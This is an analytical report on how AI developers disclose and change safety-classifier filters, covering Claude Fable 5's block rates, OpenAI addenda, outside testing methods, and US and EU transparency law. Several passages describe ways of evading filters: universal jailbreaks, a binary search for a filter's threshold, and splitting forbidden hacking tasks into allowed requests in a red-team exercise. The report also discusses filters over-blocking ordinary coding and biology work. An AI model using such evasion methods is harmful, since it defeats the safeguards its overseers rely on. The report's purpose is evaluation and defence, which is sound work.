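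When Anthropic restored the model, it said the new classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. This figure measures recall on a single attack, and the post doesn't give the number of attempts or how much their wording varied. By the 3/n limit, even a test with no failures would need about 300 independent attempts to support the claim, and 300 nearly identical prompts would be much weaker evidence.

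A filter that blocks a known attack can still be weak against new ones. In early testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's strongest universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of prohibited request) succeeded on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks. The rate fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own tests before launch, often within hours, and expects further testing to reveal more.

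Anthropic said its new classifier would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but gave no figure for the increase. This was foreseeable, since a request to read some code and fix its flaws is also routine for many programmers. The July change added errors in debugging, which is on Anthropic's published list of benign uses that it doesn't intend its classifiers to block.

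Users most needed to know how many errors the new classifier added. The announcement is consistent with it blocking an extra 0.5% of harmless coding requests or an extra 0.01%. For a company that sends 2,000 such requests a day, the higher rate would mean ten more blocks a day, and the lower rate would mean one more every five days.

The benefit also looks modest on Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. So the classifier may have done less to reduce danger than to settle a dispute that was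 keeping the whole model offline. That could still have been better for users than leaving the model offline, but the reason belongs in the record because it bears on whether Anthropic should keep the stricter filter once the dispute is over.

### What "85% fewer" leaves out

Anthropic's August announcement is more informative because it at least quantifies the change. In Anthropic's testing, the retrained biology classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks "by about 85% across our product surfaces". The company expected the difference to be most noticeable in education and in everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and also expected clinicians to get more help.

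The announcement doesn't give the fallback rate before the update. If 90% of biology requests fell back then, 13.5% still do, and if 20% did, 3% still do. A student would find the filter irritating at 13.5% but might never notice it at 3%. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so 90% is closer to the actual starting rate for June, though the filter could have changed before August.

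The 85% figure also has no stated unit. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on the weaker fallback model, Opus, after a switch, so the fall in the number of fallbacks may not match the fall in the number of requests Opus answers. If the fallbacks that disappeared came from single health questions and the remaining ones come mostly from long research conversations, the share of answers from Opus would fall by much less than 85%.

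An average reduction also doesn't show who benefits. Anthropic still blocks what it considers dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 fallbacks before the update were on such work and that all 10 remain. The update leaves 15 fallbacks in total, so mistaken blocks, as Anthropic defines them, fell by 94%, from 90 to 5, while virologists saw no reduction in fallbacks on their work.

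The phrase "in our testing" could refer to written prompts, replayed traffic or a trial with some users, and each could give a different percentage. Anthropic also attaches a footnote to the figure. A log should state the test method and any caveats in the entry itself, because people who repeat a headline number rarely copy the footnote.

The most important omission is how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That description would also fit the new filter in the invented test above, which caught 480 of 500 harmful prompts even though misses had quadrupled to 20. Anthropic illustrates the update with a diagram in which the filter's boundary moves toward the harmful side, and says the classifier has become better at subtle distinctions. This is plausible, since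 the classifier was retrained. But a higher threshold would also move the boundary, and the 85% drop in fallbacks is consistent with any mixture of better classification and a higher threshold.

### Updates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI often publishes an addendum to a system card when it updates a model, and its addenda show that a developer can compare results for two dated versions. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a change to ChatGPT's default model that was meant to improve its answers to people in distress. It reports results for both the August 15, 2025 version and the October 3 version that replaced it.

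| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, share of acceptable answers | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance, share of acceptable answers | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Extremism, share of acceptable answers | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Factual questions, accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Factual questions, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The mental health and emotional reliance tests didn't exist when the August version came out, so OpenAI ran them on that version later. It published both starting failure rates, along with the scores that got slightly worse, so readers can calculate the changes themselves. OpenAI says the update reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%, while failures on the mental health test fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a reduction of about 90%. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so neither starting rate describes normal use.

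A filter log could copy this layout, but it should also include tests of harmless conversations that the new version might handle too cautiously, which OpenAI's addendum lacks. The log should also be published sooner than the addendum, which came out on October 27, more than three weeks after the update reached users.

By the following summer, OpenAI was also stating which products used which version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update dated August 6, labels two releases of the same models "July" and "August" and states that ChatGPT's chats had moved to the August release while Codex still used the July one. Its tables have separate columns for the May and June updates of an earlier model. These details come close to a version history, which Fable 5's filters lack.

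But OpenAI ran those safety tests without its system-level safeguards, so the history covers only the model. This omission matters most when a filter compensates for a change in the model. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914, down from 0.970 for the model it replaced. OpenAI added a mitigation outside the model to keep graphic material from users. The update includes before-and-after scores for the model but none for this mitigation, so a novelist can't tell how often it will interrupt a harmless love scene.

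In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new model scored 0.901, significantly worse than its predecessor's 0.967. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in experiments with live users, and said it would investigate the disagreement. This is a useful warning about relying on test prompts alone. A filter log should have room for both kinds of result, especially when they conflict.

OpenAI's best-known figure for its filters has the same weakness as Anthropic's 85%. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those on earlier models. The card's results for its monitoring system include only recall, which was 80.6% on a difficult cybersecurity set and 94.8% on a biology set. If the whole tenfold increase came from better detection of the same activity, the earlier system would have caught only about 8% of the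 cybersecurity set. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI says its main monitor performs comparably to the previous version. Most of the increase probably comes from blocking kinds of work that OpenAI used to allow. OpenAI acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users but doesn't quantify that friction alongside the tenfold claim.

The same card shows that a model can become less restrictive while its filters become stricter. GPT-5.6 Sol itself avoided over-refusing on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. A biologist who read only that result would expect fewer interruptions and would not know that OpenAI had added a new set of classifiers around the model.

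OpenAI dates the entries in its cards' change logs and gives reasons for them. In the September 22 entry for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that it revised some health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. Like most of Anthropic's entries, this one corrects the document. OpenAI has also continued to publish addenda. By late November 2026, its *Deployment safety* listed an update to GPT-6 Luna dated October 29 and a separate October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The dates in the titles help readers put model versions in order, but filters can still change between versions, and OpenAI tells Codex users that it is "actively working to calibrate" the classifiers that reroute their requests.

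Google reports unjustified refusals only as a change from the previous model, which would work poorly in a log. After several filter changes, a reader could add up the reported differences and still not know how many harmless requests the product refuses.

### Detecting changes from outside

When a developer keeps no log, outsiders can watch its documents or its product. Watching documents is easy to automate. ConductAtlas (2026) logs successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, each with a hash, a code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. On September 4 it detected a revision that replaced two navigation links with a link to a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Individuals can also compare versions themselves. An outside archive holds a June 22 copy of the Fable 5 card, in which Anthropic lists the June 11 changes, so anyone can confirm that the next entry was added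 after the copy was made. This kind of tracking detects even the smallest edit to a card but misses any filter change that the developer never wrote down.

To find those changes, a tester has to send the product the same harmless prompts at regular intervals and compare the block rates. The June test with exam questions is a good baseline because *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives the exact version of Claude Code used. If the August update reduced blocks on exam questions by the same 85%, repeating the June test would produce about six blocks instead of 43.

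Smaller changes take many more prompts. With the sample-size formula from the previous section, an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level requires roughly these numbers:

| Block rate before | Block rate after | Prompts per round |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 20 |
| 12% | 1.8% | 93 |
| 5% | 2% | 585 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 |

These figures assume new prompts in each round. Reusing the same prompts can greatly reduce the number needed. If the changed filter lets through some previously blocked prompts and blocks no new ones, about 260 prompts are enough to distinguish a block rate of 5% from one of 2%. If it also starts blocking another 1% of the set, the tester needs about 430. Planning for 585 is sensible because nobody knows in advance how the filter will change.

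Frequent testing creates false alarms. A tester who compares results every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the filter never changes. Testing at the 0.1% level instead lowers that chance to about 5%, but the tester then needs more prompts, about 1,270, to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 2% rate. It takes less testing to treat the first alarm as a reason to run the whole set again the next day. Running the set several times at the start shows how much the results vary when the filter hasn't changed.

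The choice of prompts determines which changes the tester can see. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows Fable 5 falling back to Opus on 100% of tasks in ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. Repeating that benchmark could reveal a looser filter but not a stricter one. Algebra problems that a filter never blocks could reveal only a stricter one. The best prompts are ones that a filter sometimes blocks, and user complaints are a good place to find them. For example, the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions relays reports from developers that Fable 5 may flag ordinary work such as writing configuration prompts and building software around language models. A tester should keep some of the prompts private so that they can't end up in the developer's training data.

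The block rate can also change for reasons specific to the tester. An updated client may add text to each prompt, and the developer may treat the account differently after weeks of odd-looking questions. Running the set from a second, new account helps rule this out. Testers can also compare the developer's platform with other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's August biology update reached its own platform first, so for a time the same prompts should have produced different block rates on the two. If the block rate changes on one service and later changes the same way on the other, that is strong evidence that the filter changed.

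Outsiders can rarely measure missed harm in this way, because someone who regularly sends hundreds of harmful prompts is likely to lose their account. Public monitoring can therefore show that a filter has become looser, but not how many more harmful requests now get through. Government testers are better placed to measure this. CAISI had access to both versions of Fable 5's safeguards in June, and OpenAI gave UK AISI live feedback on its classifiers' decisions. Either agency could keep a fixed set of harmful prompts, rerun it after each change, and publish how many the filter missed without publishing the prompts.

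## What laws and voluntary standards require

Whether Anthropic had to disclose its changes to Fable 5's filters depends on laws that legislators wrote mainly to reveal catastrophic risks, such as AI help with a biological weapon. They did not write these laws to measure how often filters block harmless requests, such as homework questions.

The laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois don't expressly require developers to publish how often a product refuses harmless requests, report filter changes after release, or state whether tests ran with the filters on, all of which would be useful to users and researchers. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring the last two, but the details go mainly to a regulator.

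### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. It must also list any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use.

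Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can now meet this legal duty by putting all of this in a system card.

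None of these items is a refusal rate, though the one on restrictions comes closest. A filter that blocks almost all biology questions, as Fable 5's did at launch, in practice restricts use, so a lawyer could argue that the report has to mention it. But a sentence warning that filters may block biology questions would probably be enough, whether they block 2% of them or 90%.

SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to state whether its filters were on during a test. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For example, a developer might test a model on bioweapons questions with the filters on, then present the low score as proof that the model itself lacks the knowledge. That claim could well be prohibited as misleading, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition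 usually wouldn't cover a misleading over-refusal rate, because such rates usually have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, though general consumer protection law might.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. The original act did not require a transparency report, but legislators added a requirement modeled on California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

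The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same contents for the report and has the same prohibition on misleading statements. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also includes a section on rulemaking and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out, so New York may eventually define these duties in more detail.

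Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports are unlikely to reveal much about filters. An incident has to involve something like a death, an injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. A jailbreak that gets past a filter without causing such harm wouldn't qualify, nor would a sudden rise in mistaken blocks. Both states also exempt the reports from their public records laws, although each will publish anonymized summaries.

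### Does retuning a filter "substantially modify" a model?

If changing a safety filter can count as modifying the model, a developer has to publish a new transparency report each time it makes a large enough change to a filter. California, New York and Illinois all use the phrase "substantially modified" without defining it. Each state instead requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how they decide a model has changed enough to need a new report.

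Large developers therefore write their own test, at least initially, and are then bound by it, because they can face a penalty in California and New York for breaking their own frameworks. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports but don't need a framework, so for them the phrase has to be interpreted without one.

The laws' wording gives some support to a narrow reading, in which retuning a filter doesn't count as modifying the model. The laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to an earlier model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model's weights, but retraining a separate classifier does not. The laws also treat mitigations as measures a developer applies to address a model's risks, which suggests that a filter is not part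 of the model.

Two arguments support a broader reading. First, California and New York define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a model combined with its filters arguably fits that definition. Second, these laws are meant to inform the public about catastrophic risk, and loosening a bioweapons filter could raise that risk more than a minor round of fine-tuning would.

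The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, so routine retuning probably doesn't require a new report. That conclusion is less certain if a developer removes a filter that its published risk assessment depended on. The model's weights would be unchanged, but the public would be relying on an assessment of a much safer product.

A developer can specify in its framework which filter updates require a new report. For example, it could promise one whenever an update adds more than one percentage point to the share of harmful test prompts that a filter misses. It would then have to publish a report for the invented biology update in the previous section, which raised misses from 1% to 4%, but not for an update that raised mistaken blocks from 2% to 12% and left misses unchanged.

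Even the broader reading wouldn't help users much, because it depends on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's July cybersecurity classifier interrupted programmers more often, but it gave no reason to reassess that risk because it made Fable 5 stricter. The August biology update is a better candidate for reassessment because it let more requests through. But a new report in August would have had the same required contents as the one in June, so readers would have got an updated summary of the risks and still no block rate.

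Developers must also publish material changes to the framework itself within 30 days and justify them. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California doesn't define "material modification" either. This duty would reveal a filter change only if the framework mentioned the filter. For instance, if a framework promised a biology classifier on every product, the developer couldn't drop it from one product without amending or violating the framework.

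### Independent audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of California's transparency report requirements and adds that the risk summaries must be machine-readable. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this audit.

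Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives January 1, 2027 as the act's effective date, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later. The clause on transparency reports has no separate start date, so it presumably applies from 2027.

The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

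Auditors could help check whether developers report filter changes, because they can see records that the public can't. If a developer promises in its framework to publish a new report whenever a classifier becomes much weaker, an auditor can compare the dates of internal updates and published reports and point out any missing reports. The auditor has much less to check if the framework doesn't cover classifiers.

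The auditor checks compliance, and the act doesn't require anyone to measure mistaken blocks. A developer could therefore pass every audit while its filter blocked half of all harmless chemistry questions. Audits are also annual, so a programmer whose tool stopped working in February 2028 might not learn of a relevant filter change until 2029.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the transparency chapter of the Act's code of practice (European Commission, 2025), developers must keep documentation of these models up to date and give relevant information to companies that want to build them into their own products. Under the Act, this information should help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A company whose customers keep running into a filter would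 reasonably regard it as a limitation, but the Act refers to limitations of the model and doesn't specifically require developers to report a block rate.

Developers have further duties if a model poses systemic risk, which roughly means that it could cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

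Developers that sign the code agree to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, by the time they release a model. They have to describe all their safety mitigations and the limitations of each. The code's examples of mitigations include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, so there is much less doubt that the code covers filters than there is with the US laws.

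**Refusals of harmless requests.** A developer must list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions, and must provide the system prompt. It doesn't have to report how often the model or its filters refuse anything else. The code's introduction encourages methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but none of the commitments on Model Reports requires a developer to measure whether it has achieved this.

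The code also requires details of "safety margins", which are allowances for uncertainty when a developer decides whether a model's overall risk is acceptable. These margins aren't directly related to the band of harmless requests that Anthropic chooses to block, but someone looking for information about those blocks could confuse the two.

The code is stronger than the state laws on disclosing whether filters were on or off during testing. The Model Report must compare the systemic risks with mitigations in place against the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. It must also explain how the developer ran each relevant evaluation and how scores differ across model versions and test settings. A careful developer could hardly do this without saying which filters were on. But the requirement covers only evaluations that help in understanding systemic risk, so it wouldn't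 normally apply to a test of harmless prompts about self-harm or school biology.

Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. For Fable 5, the second version would presumably be something like Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The independent exam-question test lacked a comparison with such a version. Under the code, this access is for research on systemic risk, so a study of mistaken blocks might not qualify.

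**Filter changes after release.** A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model has been "materially undermined". If the justification relied on a biology filter, loosening that filter a lot could undermine the justification, but tightening it would not. The code has a similar asymmetry where it lists mitigations becoming "materially less effective" as a reason for a developer to reassess its whole safety framework.

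When a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. The code doesn't say whether a change to a separate classifier counts as a change to the model, so a question much like the dispute over "substantially modified" arises in Europe too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reads the code as requiring the full risk process before a "significant update" to a model. That summary is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a classifier change counts.

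A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, its behavioral tendencies and what it can access or do haven't changed. A developer that has only retuned its filters could probably rely on this exception.

Each updated Model Report must include a version number, a date, and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed. That is more detail than Anthropic's public log gave about Fable 5's filters. But the developer sends the report to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish it in full. It must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it needs only high-level descriptions of the mitigations. Users could therefore never see a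 developer's records of its filter changes, even if those records are thorough.

The AI Office can ask developers for more information. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their safety mitigations, and of how the model integrates with other software, for at least ten years after release. The AI Office could start with these documents to reconstruct a filter's history.

### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

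The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies to report error rates for another kind of automated filter. Social networks and similar services use software to find and remove posts that break the law or the service's own rules. Their regular transparency reports must include indicators of this software's accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language.

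AI filters closely resemble the automated moderation that the act covers. Both use a classifier to judge a huge amount of mostly harmless material, and people lose something when it makes a mistake. But the act was written for services that host their users' material, and applying its reporting duty to a filter on a chatbot's own answers would be a stretch.

The act doesn't say how to calculate the rate of error, which is a serious weakness. In the earlier invented example of a million requests, the classifier blocked 1% of harmless requests, and 91% of the requests it blocked were harmless. A company could report either figure as its rate of error.

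A platform can also count only the mistakes that users challenge. Meta, for example, has reported how often it reversed automated removals. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them by mistake, and one in five of the users whose posts were wrongly removed successfully complains. The platform reverses 2,000 removals and reports an error rate of 2%, though the true rate is 10%. Making it harder to complain would lower the reported rate further. This measure would work even worse for Fable 5, because Anthropic's help pages describe no way to get an individual block reversed.

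Platforms initially chose their own formats for these reports, which made them hard to compare. The European Commission later introduced a standard template, with data collection starting in July 2025 and the first reports due in early 2026. A template makes the figures easier to find and put side by side, but comparisons are of little use unless companies count the same thing.

Researchers have learned more by comparing the reports with a public database of moderation decisions. Platforms must tell users why they removed something, including whether software made the decision, and most must also send these explanations to the database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' transparency reports and found that a considerable share of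 the data was inconsistent, with the most problems at X, formerly Twitter.

The database let outsiders check the companies' totals, which made it useful even though much of its data was poor. AI developers could hardly publish every blocked request, since many would contain private or dangerous material. But a public count of blocks by date, category and filter version would allow a similar check. If a developer reported a steady block rate while outside tests and user notices showed a sharp rise, researchers would know to investigate the discrepancy.

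The act also requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, which Cooley (2026) compares with the new audits in Illinois. An auditor in the EU can check a platform's published error rates, but Illinois doesn't require AI developers to publish any.

### Voluntary standards

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups first published in 2018 and expanded in 2021, also concern the moderation of users' posts. They recommend that companies publish the accuracy of their automated systems, including how it changes over time and differs between languages and kinds of content, and that they notify affected users and let them appeal. If companies applied these recommendations to AI filters, blocked users would learn more than they would under any of the three state laws, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

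The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In its first edition, in 2023, developers earned points for a change log, for published evaluations of their mitigations, for explaining enforcement actions to users, and for an appeals process. Most of these points concern whether a document or process exists, so a developer could get the point for a change log that records new models but leaves out new filters.

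The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also changed some of the indicators. IBM scored 95 in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found that companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release, a category that would include data on mistaken blocks. The overall scores are a poor measure of disclosure about filters, because most of the points are for other subjects, such as training data and computing power.

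### The instruments compared

The entries for the state laws and the EU code follow their wording, and "possibly" marks a duty that depends on interpretation.

| Instrument | Publish refusals of harmless requests? | Report filter changes after release? | State whether filters were on in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Possibly, if the change makes the model "substantially modified" | Not expressly, but misleading claims about catastrophic risk are prohibited |
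| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Possibly, as in California | Not expressly, as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | No | Possibly, and an auditor checks compliance | Not expressly, as in California |
| EU AI Act, duties for all general-purpose models | No | Possibly, in documentation for the regulator and for companies that build on the model | Not expressly |
| EU code, safety chapter (voluntary) | No, only the topics the model should refuse | Possibly, to the AI Office, if the change undermines the case for release | In effect yes for systemic risk, in a report to the AI Office |
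| EU Digital Services Act (online platforms) | Error rates for automated moderation | No log, but repeated reports can show changes in accuracy | Not applicable |
| Santa Clara Principles (voluntary, online platforms) | Accuracy of automated moderation | Changes in accuracy over time | Not applicable |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 indicators (voluntary) | No | Credit for a change log, which need not cover filters | Credit for publishing evaluations of mitigations |

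## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The law mostly leaves developers to decide how much to publish about their filters. One dated page could hold most of what users and researchers need. Some details should stay private, though, because they would help people get around the filters.

### A one-page disclosure

Most system cards are already long. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and concludes that linking evidence to claims more clearly in public would improve cards more than adding pages. In the weaker documents, readers can't tell exactly which version the developer tested or how it monitors the system after release. Both gaps matter a great deal for filters because they can change every few weeks.

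The template below is this reference's own proposal. The middle column contains what Anthropic had published about Claude Fable 5 by the end of September 2026.

| Field | Published for Fable 5 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and date: model, filter versions, fallback model, system prompt | Model, system prompts, and Opus 5 as the fallback for biology; no filter versions | Partly published |
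| Scope: what each filter should block and allow | Detailed list for cybersecurity; a few examples for biology and AI development | Partly published |
| Block rate, with its unit and period | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, from early data at launch | Partly published |
| False-positive rate, with its definition | No rate; about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the August update | Missing |
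| Missed harmful requests | Several cybersecurity results; no figure for the August biology filter | Partly published |
| Harmless test prompts, by subject | 0.01% refused through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai; separate rates for three sensitive areas, but none for school biology or chemistry | Partly published |
| Scores with filters on and off, side by side | 84.3% and 88.0% on one coding benchmark; cybersecurity benchmarks with filters off only | Partly published |
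| User notices, by product | Notices in the apps; reasons and category codes in the API | Published |
| Change log for the filters | One change in the system card's log; the others in separate posts | Partly published |

Someone deciding whether to use Fable 5 for biology homework or debugging most needs to know how often harmless requests trigger its filters, and that figure is missing. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide for programmers, warns that harmless technical work "sometimes" triggers them, which could mean once a day or once a year.

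Another problem is that the session figure and the harmless-prompt results come from June, before the filter changes of July and August. A page dated August 7 would have to leave most of its rates blank or repeat figures for filters that Anthropic no longer used.

Outside testers have filled some of the gaps. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. In the independent test with exam questions, the rate was 36%. The testers asked different questions, and none of these results measures ordinary use.

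Anthropic once published an estimate that its hidden safeguard on AI development affected 0.03% of traffic. It removed that figure when it revised the system card on June 11, though copies survive on sites such as jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. A developer that updates its disclosure page should therefore keep every earlier version online. Samadi raised a similar concern in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026) about OpenAI's move from fixed documents to updatable web pages, which makes earlier claims harder to cite and preserve.

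Users also trust an AI company less when it changes a system without telling them. Fortune reported that Anthropic faced a wave of complaints earlier in 2026 after it quietly changed Claude Code in ways that software developers said made it worse.

### Why both scores belong on the page

With two scores side by side, readers can see how capable the model is and how much of that capability the public gets. Outsiders can also check the filtered score, because anyone with an account can rerun a benchmark on Fable 5 with its filters on, while very few people can run one on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a review by researchers at a Norwegian institute, who compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest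 results, in some cases because Anthropic used configurations that it doesn't offer through its public API.

The researchers at Simula found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about comparisons with competing models and test questions that had leaked into training data. They were most critical of how Anthropic presented declines in safety, which its card reported beneath a reassuring headline. A fixed template would make this harder, because a worse number would appear in the same place as last month's better one.

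Meta already publishes something close to a side-by-side comparison, but it covers risk and not usefulness. According to Samadi, Meta's report on Muse Spark states that the model probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Readers can therefore distinguish the risk of the model alone from the risk of the product with safeguards. To judge usefulness, they would also need to know how many harmless chemistry questions the safeguards block.

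Google describes Gemini 3 Pro in a model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. Samadi has no objection to several documents as long as readers have a clear route through them, and a one-page disclosure could provide that route. But readers of such a page may remember a risk label and forget how the developer arrived at it, a weakness Samadi points out in OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o. To reduce this problem, the page should give each rate and its denominator in the same cell.

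### Would the figures help attackers?

Developers seem to have said little in public against publishing block rates. Anthropic came closest when it defended its hidden safeguard, partly out of concern that users could probe a visible one. That concern applies much more to information about individual requests than to overall block rates.

Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request and orders them from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous. She tries the middle one, sees whether the filter blocks it, discards half the list, and repeats. If the filter is consistent, she needs only ten tries to find the point where blocking starts. She couldn't work out that point from knowing that the filter blocks 1% of all traffic. The exact threshold would help her only if she could also see each request's score. A set of sample prompts with verdicts would save her some tries.

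Attackers can already see from the product itself when the filter blocks a request. Anthropic gives its automated attacker 400 calls to the filtered model on each task, tells it when the filter blocks a request, and lets it rewind the conversation to try something else. In June, an attacker with this access got Fable 5 to complete only 5% of the tasks. If seeing hundreds of individual filter decisions helps attackers so little, publishing a monthly percentage is unlikely to help them much more.

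Anthropic has published far more revealing information than a rate. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic listed 35 kinds of cybersecurity work in four tiers, from prohibited to benign, along with a few subjects that its cybersecurity filter doesn't cover. For example, it classes reverse engineering malware, which means taking it apart to see how it works, as benign, but debugging malware as prohibited. A criminal can use the list to choose how to describe a task, but a security team can also use it to check whether Fable 5 suits its work before paying for it, and to recognize a mistaken block.

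Later testing gives some idea of how much such a list could help an attacker. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved only finding and patching a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into smaller requests that were each allowed because they were defensive or educational. Knowing what the policy allows makes it easier to split tasks this way. But the testers never produced a complete working attack using Fable 5.1 alone, and they could have discovered the allowed categories by trial and error.

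The case for withholding detail is stronger for biology. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biological work look like ordinary research, and the worst outcome is far more serious than a break-in at one company. Anthropic has named only the broad areas of biology that it blocks, and withholding a finer list seems reasonable. But these risks don't justify withholding the share of harmless biology questions that the filter blocks, because an attacker would mostly learn from that figure that the filter is strict.

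A breakdown of a filter's miss rate can be dangerous to publish even when the overall rate is not. Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful test prompts in most languages but 40% in one language that makes up 8% of the test, for an overall rate of about 5%. The overall rate would discourage most attackers, but the breakdown would tell them which language to use. The developer should give the breakdown to government testers and publish it only after fixing the weakness. It can publish the false-positive rate for that language immediately, since speakers of the language need it and it gives attackers little help.

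*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* takes a similar position on disclosure in general. It accepts that some redactions are legitimate and that developers should not publish technical details in ways that make misuse easier. But it argues that readers should be able to follow the chain from threat to evidence to decision, and to see what the developer has left out. A page that lists missed-harm rates by language as withheld meets that standard better than one that doesn't mention them.

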